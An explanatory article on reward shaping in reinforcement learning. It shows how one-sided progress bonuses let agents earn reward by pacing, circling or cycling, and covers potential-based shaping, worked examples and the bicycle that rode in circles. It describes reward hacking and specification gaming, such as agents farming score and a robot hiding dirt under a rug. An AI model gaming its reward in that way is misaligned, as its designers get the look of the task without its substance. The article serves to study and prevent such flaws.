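# Progress rewards that pay for approach but not for retreat

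## What a progress bonus is and how it can be one-sided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers decide what earns reward, and they often include a progress bonus, a small reward each time the program gets closer to its goal. If there is no penalty for moving away, the program can back up and earn the same bonus again by returning. Researchers have run into this fault in racing games, indoor navigation and language models, and in a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles.

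### A robot and a door

Suppose a robot in a room has to reach the door. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

The robot's *state* is where it stands and which way it faces at a given moment. An *action* is what it does next, such as a step of one metre. After each action, the robot is in a new state and receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The robot's *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and the robot learns by changing this rule to earn more reward. The *agent* is the robot together with its policy. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the robot reaches the door or runs out of time. The *base reward* is the reward for the task itself, which here is 10 points for reaching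 the door and nothing for anything else.

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the total reward of an episode with later rewards counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard formula:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, ten points at the door add about 8.3 to the return on the twentieth step and about 5.5 on the sixtieth, so the robot has a reason to hurry. Designers do not always want this. Yang and colleagues note that nearly all reinforcement learning on language models sets γ to 1, which works because a piece of text has a finite length, so the sum stays finite.

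### Why designers pay for progress

A base reward given only at the door describes the task exactly, but the robot learns very slowly from it. Before training, the robot moves more or less at random. If it picks one of four directions at each step and the door is ten steps away in a straight line, it will take the direct route about once in a million episodes. Longer routes also lead to the door, so the odds of reaching it are better than that, but most early episodes still end with a return of zero.

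The robot learns almost nothing from an episode like that, because nothing in it shows which steps were good. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, for language models that carry out household and shopping tasks. When only final success is rewarded, every step of a failed episode has zero future reward, including the steps that made real progress. The problem is extreme in the dungeon game NetHack, where winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but Dharna and colleagues report that wins are so rare that a reward for winning alone gives no usable signal.

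The usual remedy is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward added to the base reward to guide learning. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a legged robot that must reach a target location and receives its main reward only at the end of the episode. Early in training, the robot also receives a reward for any velocity in the right direction. This extra reward disappears automatically after a few training iterations, so it does not constrain the robot's final behaviour.

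A shaping reward that stays in place becomes part of what the agent maximises. NetHack agents commonly train on the game score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of going down. This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward measures the task, without doing what the designer wanted. Yang and colleagues see this risk as inseparable from shaping, since the policy can exploit each added term.

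### Two formulas that differ only on the way back

For the robot, the obvious shaping reward is a progress bonus. Let d be the distance to the door in metres. After every step the training program compares the distance before the step with the distance after it, and the designer can turn the comparison into a reward in two ways:

- **Two-sided bonus:** d(before) − d(after)
- **One-sided bonus:** max(0, d(before) − d(after))

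max(0, x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Both formulas give one point for each metre of approach and nothing when the distance stays the same. For each metre of retreat, the two-sided bonus subtracts one point and the one-sided bonus subtracts nothing.

In an example walk of six one-metre steps, the robot starts five metres from the door, advances two metres, retreats two and advances two again.

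| Step | d before | d after | Two-sided bonus | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **+2** | **+4** |

The robot ends two metres closer to the door than it began, so the two-sided total is 2. The one-sided total is 4, because the robot walked from five metres to three twice and lost no points for walking back in between. Without discounting, the one-sided total for any walk equals the net progress towards the door plus the total distance retreated. Each metre that the robot retreats and later recovers therefore adds a point, and only the length of the episode limits how many it can collect. The two-sided total depends only on where the robot starts and ends, and its formula is the simplest case of potential-based shaping.

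Real systems use the two-sided form. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test in which a humanoid robot positions a ladder, climbs it, changes a light bulb and puts the old bulb in a crate. It measures progress on each part of the job as the fraction of the starting distance that the robot has covered, from 0 at the start to 1 on arrival, and the reward at each step is the change in that fraction. Over an episode, penalties for retreat cancel rewards for approach, so the total is the net change. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) uses the same form, with a weighted sum of the distance to the goal and the robot's heading error as d.

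Distance to a goal can also be abstract. Chen and colleagues break an online purchase into conditions such as product type, size, scent and price. They score an agent by how many it has verified, giving less weight to any that rest on an uncorrected mistake. An agent that picks body wash when the customer asked for lotion loses points and regains them when it corrects the choice.

A two-sided bonus gives no net reward for pacing back and forth, but it does not penalise it either. A round trip earns zero, the same as standing still. *Think before Go* (2026), which studies robots that search indoors for a place shown in a picture, criticises this limitation. A robot unsure of its way can fall into turning left and right or backtracking, and a distance term of this kind does not explicitly penalise the wasted motion. Designers who want the robot to hurry usually add a small fixed penalty per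 step or rely on the discount factor.

### One-sided on purpose

Some designers choose the one-sided form deliberately. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trains a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars. At least one pillar blocks the straight line from the start to any goal, so the arm has to go around and may have to move away from the goal for a while. Hao uses max(0, d(before) − d(after)) so that the bonus doesn't penalize this detour.

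The motive is understandable, but I would not put much weight on it, because a two-sided bonus only charges for a detour provisionally.

The arm makes up the penalty as it approaches the goal again. A designer can also avoid the penalty by measuring d along the shortest passable route, as *Think before Go* does, because following that route around an obstacle never increases d.

In Hao's system, the one-sided bonus doesn't penalize retreat, but the rest of the reward does. At every step the arm loses a fixed 0.05 points plus an amount proportional to its distance from the goal. The bonus also had little effect. At the pillar size used in training, the arm reached the goal without a collision in 94.3% of episodes with the bonus and 93.7% without it.

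*Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2023) has a similar arrangement. The agent earns a bonus of between 0.03 and 0.10 for a step that brings it closer to the goal, depending on how directly it heads there, and no bonus for a step away. But every step also carries a penalty of at least 0.1, so the total for a single step is never above zero.

### One-sided by accident

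A bonus can also become one-sided unintentionally, for example when designers clip negative rewards to zero. Designers of walking robots have good reason to do this, because the robot may otherwise learn to fall. Early in training, it does nearly everything badly and collects penalties at every step, and falling over stops the penalties by ending the episode.

LeggedGym-Ex, a software framework for training walking robots, offers such a floor. For each step, the program adds up all the reward terms, optionally replaces a negative total with zero, and only then applies the penalty for ending the episode (*legged_robot.py*). The option is on by default (*legged robot config*).

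Suppose a designer adds a two-sided distance bonus to a system with this floor, which raises any negative total reward to 0. A metre forward adds 1. A metre back should subtract 1, but if no other term outweighs that penalty, the floor turns it into 0, and the result is exactly the one-sided formula. The floor also removes any other penalties on the same step, such as one meant to discourage dawdling. If the other terms add up to a large positive number, the total stays above zero and the penalty for retreat still counts. Whether the bonus is one-sided therefore depends on terms unrelated to distance, which makes the fault hard to spot by reading the bonus alone.

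Designers sometimes apply a minimum of zero to a single term instead. A sample in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* rewards forward speed relative to power consumption and sets negative results to zero. That term doesn't penalize walking backward, so a robot that shuffles back and forth earns reward each time it moves forward.

Checkpoints can produce the same asymmetry without a max or a floor in the formula. Suppose the designer draws a line three metres from the door and gives the robot one point whenever it crosses the line toward the door. The robot can earn more points by stepping back and crossing again. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives a simulated race car 0.01 for passing each of 19 checkpoints and 0.1 for completing a lap, along with a reward for speed and a penalty of 1 for hitting a wall.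 The published reward has no penalty for going back through a checkpoint. The car may still be unable to exploit this, since the simulator may not credit the same checkpoint twice in a lap. *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (2022) includes an explicit penalty for passing checkpoints in reverse.

Another remedy is to reward each checkpoint only once. Bushuyeu and colleagues do this with their bonuses for finished parts of the job. A bulb in its socket stays there, so a bonus given at every step would reward the robot for waiting until time ran out instead of finishing the job.

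Training language models requires the same precaution. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives failed attempts some credit for steps that match those of a successful one, but only when a match is further along the successful attempt than any already credited. Without that rule, an agent that kept returning to similar situations could earn credit for the same milestone several times. Removing this rule alone caused a modest drop in overall success, from 93.7% to 90.1%.

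The least obvious way for a bonus to become one-sided is for a two-sided bonus to apply only inside some region. Suppose the robot must face the door when it arrives. The designer rewards turning toward the door and equally penalizes turning away, but only within one metre of the door, because the robot's heading hardly matters on the far side of the room. The robot can then turn toward the door inside this circle to collect the bonus, back out, turn away without penalty, and go back in to repeat the cycle. A two-sided distance bonus does not prevent this, because the reward for going back in cancels the penalty for backing out.

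*Think before Go* describes a reward with this structure, taken from an earlier navigation method called ZER. The distance term applies everywhere, but the term for turning toward the goal view applies only within a metre of the goal. Both terms penalize movement in the wrong direction wherever they apply. However, the robot can earn the turning bonus within that metre, leave, and then turn back without losing the bonus.

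## Why charging for retreat makes the bonus safe

A robot that can earn points by walking back and forth may still do better to finish if the reward for finishing is large enough. We can work out how large it must be using the example of a corridor with a door at one end.

As before, d is the robot's distance from the door, here in whole metres. Each action moves the robot one metre toward the door, moves it one metre away or leaves it where it is. The robot earns a one-sided bonus of c points for every step closer. Reaching the door earns a further G points and ends the episode. For now, there is no time limit.

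### How large the payment at the door must be

Suppose the robot is one metre from the door. If it goes through, it earns G + c immediately. If it steps back instead, it earns nothing for that step and then c for stepping forward again. By repeating this forever it collects c on every second step, for a return of

γc + γ³c + γ⁵c + … = γc / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the sum is 49.75. Finishing is better only if G + 1 exceeds that, so G must be more than 48.75. The robot in the earlier example got 10 points at the door and 1 point per metre, so with a one-sided bonus and no time limit, its best policy is never to go through the door.

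Pacing for a while and then finishing is no better than pacing forever. After each round trip the robot is back where it started with the same options, so if one round trip was worth making, the next one is too. The shortest round trip, right in front of the door, gives the highest return. Longer ones give slightly less because the bonuses come later, and a robot that keeps retreating ten metres and coming back has a return of 47.5.

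The discount factor makes a large difference to the payment required:

| γ | Return from pacing forever (c = 1) | G must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 499.75 | 498.75 |

With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, no reward G is large enough to stop the robot from pacing. The episode then needs a time limit, and the robot can pace until just before the limit, step through the door and still collect all of G.

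### Charging for part of the retreat, or for time

A cautious designer might charge something for retreat, but less than the bonus for approach. Let the charge be βc, with β between 0 and 1. One round trip from the robot's place by the door now earns

−βc + γc = (γ − β)c

Pacing therefore still earns points whenever β is below γ. With β = 0.5 and the same numbers as before, pacing forever is worth 24.6 and G has to exceed 23.6, so charging half the bonus for retreat only roughly halves the value of pacing. At β = 0.99 a round trip earns nothing, and at β = 1 it loses 0.01 points.

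Another option is to leave retreat free and charge a fixed cost k for every step. A round trip then earns

−k + γ(c − k) = γc − (1 + γ)k

which falls to zero when k reaches γc/(1 + γ), or 0.497 for c = 1. The cost has to be about half the bonus because the robot takes two steps to earn each bonus. The step penalty in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, which is never smaller than the bonus, is about twice what the corridor requires. A smaller cost also helps a little. With k = 0.1, G has to exceed 38.9 rather than 48.75.

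The figure of one half is specific to the corridor, though. On a slope where the robot can slide back three metres in one step and climb up again in three, it earns three bonuses in four steps, so the step penalty has to be about three quarters of the bonus. A step penalty also applies to useful steps and, like the penalties on walking robots, can make falling over worthwhile. Charging for retreat at the full rate needs no such tuning, because the charge for a three-metre slide is three times the charge for a one-metre step back.

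### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace an earlier version to Porteus in 1975.) The designer picks any potential Φ, a number for each state, and adds this to the base reward at each step:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The same policies are then best for the combined reward and for the base reward alone. This holds even for a poor potential, such as one where Φ is highest in the corner farthest from the door.

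The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, its three shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Both cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The same cancellation works for any number of steps N, so

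return with shaping = return without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The robot cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state comes before its first action. The other extra term, γᴺΦ(s_N), depends on where and when the episode ends. If the episode never ends, this term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The designer can make it zero in episodes that do end by setting the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

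Because shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, a policy that falls one point short of the best return still falls one point short after shaping. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper, that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

In the corridor, with c = 1 and Φ = −d, a step back from one metre away earns 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −0.98, and the step forward again earns 2 − 0.99 × 1 = 1.01. Repeating these two steps forever earns a discounted total of 1, while going through the door earns 1 + G. Finishing is therefore better for any positive G, whereas with the one-sided bonus G had to be more than 48.75.

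### What necessity does and does not mean

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which people often describe as showing that potential-based shaping is "necessary". If a shaping reward does not have the potential-based form, it changes the best policy for some combination of environment and base reward. It still does no harm in many other environments. They qualify the result in the abstract, writing that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made".

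With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the one-sided bonus in the corridor is harmless if the reward for reaching the door is 60 but ruinous if it is 40. If the robot cannot step back, the bonus is harmless whatever the reward at the door.

Knowing something about the environment widens the choice of safe rewards, but only if the knowledge is of the right kind. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the transition probabilities make the expected shaping reward the same for every action in every state, so the shaping is harmless whatever its form. Knowing only that some moves are impossible helps much less. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved that potential-based shaping is still the only form that is safe for every base reward and every environment consistent with that knowledge. They assume that, wherever a state has two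 possible successors, some consistent environment might let the agent choose between them.

Any other bonus therefore needs its own argument that it is safe in the given environment. Rewarding each checkpoint only once, for instance, removes the profitable cycle but doesn't give the general guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate but can still change which route the agent prefers. If a checkpoint worth 15 points is at the end of a side passage, the robot may detour to collect it even though the task is to reach the door.

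### The missing discount factor

The two-sided bonus in the earlier example was d(before) − d(after), with no γ in it. The potential-based form with Φ = −d is d(before) − γd(after). The two are the same only when γ = 1. Otherwise,

d(before) − d(after) = [d(before) − γd(after)] − (1 − γ)d(after)

The part in square brackets is potential-based, so it cannot change the best policy. The remainder is a penalty on every step, proportional to the robot's distance from the door after that step. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.2 points per step at 20 metres and 0.01 at one metre. Hao's robot arm was deliberately given a distance penalty of this kind.

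If the whole task is to reach the door soon, the extra penalty mostly pushes the robot in the direction it should go anyway. It can do harm when the robot can also get base reward for something far from the door. Suppose the robot starts at a charging point 20 metres from the door and gets 0.1 points of base reward for each step it stays there. Reaching the door still gives 10 points, there is no time limit, and γ is 0.99.

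| Reward | Return from staying | Return from walking to the door |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| With the plain difference | 10.0 | 26.5 |
| With the potential-based form | 30.0 | 28.3 |

Under the base reward, the robot does better by staying than by walking. The plain difference makes walking better because it gives a point per metre walked and nothing for staying. The potential-based form adds 20 points to both returns, so staying remains better by the original 1.7 points.

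The potential-based form adds the same total reward whether a robot stands still or walks to the door, so it favours neither choice. A robot that stays 20 metres from the door earns 20 − 0.99 × 20 = 0.2 points on every step, and would earn more per step if it stood farther away. But from this starting point, shaping adds a discounted total of 20 points whatever the robot does. A robot that stands still receives them a little at a time forever, while one that walks to the door receives them within 20 steps.

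The same holds for cycles. With γ below 1 and a negative potential, any loop of n steps that starts and ends at distance d earns (1 − γⁿ)d under potential-based shaping. This is positive, but standing still for n steps earns just as much. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) states that no cycle yields a net benefit, which in this case is true only relative to other ways of spending the time.

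These small rewards matter more during training, before the agent has learned how they add up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that a negative potential gives positive rewards for small enough retreats. In the corridor, a one-metre retreat earns points only when the agent is more than 99 metres from the door. But many robots act 100 times a second, and at walking pace they move about a centimetre per action. With γ still at 0.99, a one-centimetre retreat earns points anywhere more than 99 centimetres from the door. A step forward always earns more than a step back, so the best policy is safe, but an agent that tries backing up first will get a positive reward for it. A positive potential does the opposite and penalizes small advances.

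This may be why some designers prefer the plain difference even though they know the theorem. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, 2023) found that including the discount factor in the shaping term could make training unstable. They set the factor to 1 in the shaping term and kept it at 0.99 for the return, accepting that this technically gave up the theorem's guarantee. Training then converged faster and far more stably.

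### Where the episode ends

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains from the proof, and the designer has to deal with it whenever episodes end. Grześ illustrates the problem with an agent that can choose between two goals. One has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the worthless goal gives the agent 1,000γ points, and entering the valuable one gives 100 + 10γ. For any γ above about 0.1, shaping makes the agent choose the wrong goal.

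The remedy is to compute the last shaping reward as usual, but with the potential of the final state set to zero. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent had built up on the way. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't work, because the states just before the two goals could differ in potential by the same amount.

With Φ = −d, the potential at the door is already zero. Time limits are easier to overlook. An episode can time out in any state, and the potential of that final state has to be zero for that episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the robot only passes through it.

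Suppose the robot is at the charging point, 20 metres from the door, with 15 steps left, so it can't reach the door in time. Staying earns 1.4 points of base reward. If the designer leaves Φ = −d in force at the time-out, walking 15 metres toward the door raises the leftover term from −20γ¹⁵ to −5γ¹⁵, a gain of 12.9 points. That is enough to make the robot leave the charger for a door it can't reach. Setting the final potential to zero removes this gain.

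Some designers want the robot to get as close to the goal as it can. When the base reward is given only at the goal, a final potential of zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close the robot gets. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes this and keeps the final potential to speed up learning.

Setting the final potential to zero has a side effect. A robot that times out 20 metres from the door receives about 20 points on the last step. Over the whole episode, those points only refund earlier charges, but a robot that can't observe how much time is left sees a large reward for entering an ordinary patch of floor. Müller and Kudenko observed this problem in a grid world where every step carried a one-point penalty and they had shifted the potential to large negative values. In some runs, the agent got stuck moving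 back and forth into a state where an earlier episode had timed out. In theory, enough random exploration would eventually have led these agents to the goal, but not within the training budget.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under the base reward, but the base reward may be wrong. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt. The base reward came from a sensor that could not distinguish a clean cell from one where the robot had covered the dirt with a rug. Osei added potential-based shaping for distance to the nearest dirt or to the bin. The trained robot covered two patches and delivered no dirt to the bin, yet its sensor score reached 23 out of a maximum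 of about 24. Shaping did not create this exploit, and no choice of potential could have removed it.

Even with a correct base reward, the theorem covers only which policy is best, not how soon the agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls it "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement" and adds that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

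Wiewiora's result explains why. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an estimate of the future return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves one estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Wiewiora compared a Q-learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with each state's potential added to the estimates for that state's actions. Given the same experience, both change their estimates identically. If they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all such learners do, they also behave identically.

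Shaping of this kind is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is. The guess saves the agent time if it is good, but otherwise the agent has to unlearn it. Wiewiora notes that when the starting estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. Estimates that are too high are safer in deterministic environments, where the agent then needs only polynomial time.

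The ideal guess would be the true value of each state, the best return available from it. Ng and colleagues tested approximations to this. In one experiment, as Klassen describes it, an agent crossed a grid from corner to corner, losing a point per step, and each move went as intended with probability 0.8. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gave a rough estimate of the steps remaining, and the potential was the negative of that estimate. Ng and colleagues reported that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

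But even perfect values do not always make learning fast. Müller and Kudenko used them as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so that the best action in each state earned zero and every other action earned less. An agent whose value estimates started at zero learned quickly, but agents whose estimates started at −1 or at 1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. When every estimate starts at −1, the first action the agent tries can look better than the untried ones, so it keeps repeating a poor choice. When every estimate starts at 1, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before the best one stands out.

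The same paper then varied a constant added to the potential of every non-terminal state. The constant doesn't change which states the potential favours or which policy is best. But in a grid world with a reward only at the goal, it determined whether the agent learned the task within 250,000 steps. For each starting value in the agent's table of estimates, only the matching constant worked. This is a serious limitation in practice, because a designer who trains a neural network has no table to inspect and only a rough idea of the starting estimates.

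Jeon and colleagues ran an early test on something much more complicated than a grid, training a simulated humanoid robot with ten leg joints to run at commanded speeds. One group of robots had only the base reward. A second also earned points at every step for good posture, such as an upright body at the right height. A third earned points when the same posture measures improved and lost points when they got worse. Over ten runs per group, the third learned only marginally faster, but its results varied about half as much from run to run.

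The larger benefit was less tuning for the designers. When Jeon and colleagues scaled the posture rewards from a tenth to ten times their normal size, the two-sided version was far less sensitive than direct rewards for posture. Robots rewarded directly for posture tended to pursue it at the expense of running. Their average body height was 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.60 the designers had specified, while robots rewarded for improvement averaged 0.639 metres and earned slightly more base reward.

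Results from more recent tests are mixed. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) used a trading game with a known solution, so the true values could serve as the potential. Across five pairs of training runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and it helped in only three of the pairs. It also made the reward per step about 75% more variable. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, but even a perfect potential did not make the problem easy. In *RECREG* (2026), which studies agents that must respect safety rules while they learn, potential-based shaping slightly destabilised one method and caused another to collapse into a policy that was safe but earned nothing.

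The most informative of these tests for distance bonuses is in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026). The agent sees only a small area around itself and has to cross a grid with lava in the way to reach a goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on the shortest passable path with one based on straight-line distance. Both have the same guarantee, but only the path-based potential clearly sped up learning. The straight-line potential did no better than the base reward alone and more than doubled lava deaths early in training, presumably because the straight line to the goal often runs through the lava. With a third bonus, which was not potential-based and had positive cycles, the agent failed to learn the task in all 20 runs.

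The path-based potential sometimes failed too. On a different map, with a five-by-five-cell view, some agents trained with it got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small payments for standing still were the cause, so they changed those payments by shifting the potential by a constant, but the loops remained.

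## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, wanted a program to learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) reports that in their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles.

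### Balancing first, then steering

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing task on its own. At each time step, the agent receives the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chooses how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The simulated bicycle has a vertical front fork, which simplifies the equations but makes balancing harder.

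The only reward in this task was a penalty for falling over, after which the bicycle started again from the same place. In the first 151 attempts of one training run, the longest ride was seven metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. The agent could ride in any direction, since the penalty did not depend on where the bicycle went.

The second task added a goal 1,000 metres away. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), Randløv and Alstrøm used one neural network to balance and another to steer. A reward for reaching the goal would be rare and come long after the actions that earned it, unlike a penalty for falling, which is frequent and comes soon after the mistake that caused it. They therefore added a reward for heading towards the goal.

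The learning method was Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning. Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates account for the effects of the agent's own mistakes. The λ sets how quickly a record of recent decisions fades. When a reward or penalty arrives, the latest decisions get most of the credit or blame. Randløv gives a typical half-life of about 35 time steps for this record, which is very short compared with a ride of a kilometre.

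### The circles and two explanations for them

The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that this happened because the reward function rewarded circling and because circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle.

Textbook mechanics supports the second reason. A bicycle in a steady turn can hold a constant lean because turning counteracts gravity's tendency to tip it over. At 10 kilometres an hour, the lean is about 2.3 degrees for a circle with a radius of 20 metres and 0.9 degrees for one of 50 metres. An agent that has just learned to balance can therefore ride in a wide circle by leaning only slightly. To ride straight at a goal, it has to keep its average lean at zero and also correct every drift in direction.

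It is hard to say how much the reward contributed, because there are two explanations and only one observation. Randløv and Alstrøm mention the circles only briefly, as a problem they had before the system worked, and they do not compare agents that differed only in whether they were penalized for retreating. Perhaps an agent with a better reward would also have circled for a while before it learned to steer.

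They then made the reward depend on the angle between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal, so the agent lost points when the bicycle pointed well away from the goal. With the revised reward, the agent learned to balance and ride to the goal. The 2024 paper notes that later algorithms managed the task without any shaping reward, so the bonus helped the learning methods of the time, but the task itself doesn't require it.

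### What a lap earns

To see how much reward circling can earn, suppose the agent rides in a circle of radius r, with the goal outside the circle. It gains one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away.

During one lap, the bicycle is closest to the goal at one point of the circle and farthest away at the opposite point. These two distances differ by the diameter, 2r. The agent spends half the lap gaining 2r metres, for which it earns 2r points, and the other half losing them again for free. The lap is 2πr metres long, so the agent earns

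2r / 2πr = 1/π ≈ 0.32 points per metre

Riding straight at the goal earns one point per metre. A circle of radius 20 metres earns 40 points for 126 metres of riding, and one of radius 50 metres earns 100 points for 314 metres, so circling earns about 32% of the full rate whatever the radius. This kind of bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer one size to another, so the size depends on what is easiest to balance. That fits the remark about stable circles but does not prove it.

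A stretched loop earns more points per metre than a circle. On a track with two 100-metre straights, one toward the goal and one away from it, joined by half-circles of radius 20 metres, the agent earns 140 points in 326 metres. As the straights get longer, the rate approaches half a point per metre, which is what the robot in the corridor earned by pacing.

| Way of riding | One-sided bonus per 100 m | Two-sided bonus per 100 m |
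|---|---|---|
| Straight toward the goal | 100 | 100 |
| Long loop with 100 m straights | 43 | 0 |
| Circle of any radius | 32 | 0 |
| Wandering, all headings equally likely | 32 on average | 0 on average |
| Straight away from the goal | 0 | −100 |

(The figures for wandering assume a goal so distant that its direction hardly changes.)

The row for wandering may matter most early in training. Under a one-sided bonus, a bicycle that points in every direction equally often earns 32% of the maximum, the same as one that circles. An agent that can balance but doesn't know where the goal is can therefore earn that much just by staying upright, whereas a two-sided bonus would give it nothing on average until it learned to steer.

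### Why the agent stayed near the start

It is puzzling that the agent circled around its starting point, because this was not the best it could do even under the faulty reward. Riding straight earns three times as much per metre as circling, so a perfect rider would ride straight for most of the kilometre and only then decide whether to finish or to loop just outside the goal.

But a learner has to choose among the things it can already do. Suppose at some stage in training it can ride 100 metres toward the goal before it falls, but 1,000 metres in a circle. Ignoring discounting, riding straight earns 100 points and circling earns 318. Circling earns more whenever the learner can ride more than π times as far in a circle as in a straight line. The penalty for falling also favours circling, because it comes sooner on the straight ride. With a two-sided bonus, circling would earn almost nothing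 and the straight ride would still earn 100 points.

Sarsa can strengthen this preference because it estimates the value of each action given how clumsily the agent currently rides, and a stable circle tolerates small errors. To discover that riding straight is worth more, the agent would have to practise until it got good at it, and meanwhile it would earn less reward than it does by circling.

The reward at the goal, however large, has no effect on learning until the agent first receives it. Even then, the fading record assigns most of the credit to the last few dozen decisions. The value has to spread back to the start over many more rides toward the goal, and an agent that circles near the start makes few of them.

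### The same fault without a bicycle

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) built what they call a minimal working example of the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent has no balance to keep, so the physics of riding can't explain its behavior. It starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner within 10,000 steps. It earns one point for every move right or down and loses nothing for moving left or up. The discount factor is 0.99.

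In 50 independent runs of 100 episodes each, the agents with this bonus got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, while agents with no bonus improved. The agents with the bonus were learning to collect it instead of finishing, as the corridor calculation predicts. With the same bonus and discount factor, the reward for reaching the goal would have had to be more than 48.75 points to make finishing worthwhile, and in this task it was 1 point.

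The grid differs somewhat from the bicycle problem because its bonus depends on the chosen move rather than the distance gained. If a move into the outer wall leaves the agent in place, as in most grid worlds, the agent can keep choosing to move right at the edge and earn a point on every step without retreating. This would yield 100 points with discounting, about twice as much as pacing. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the decline to a cycle of positive rewards, which covers both behaviours.

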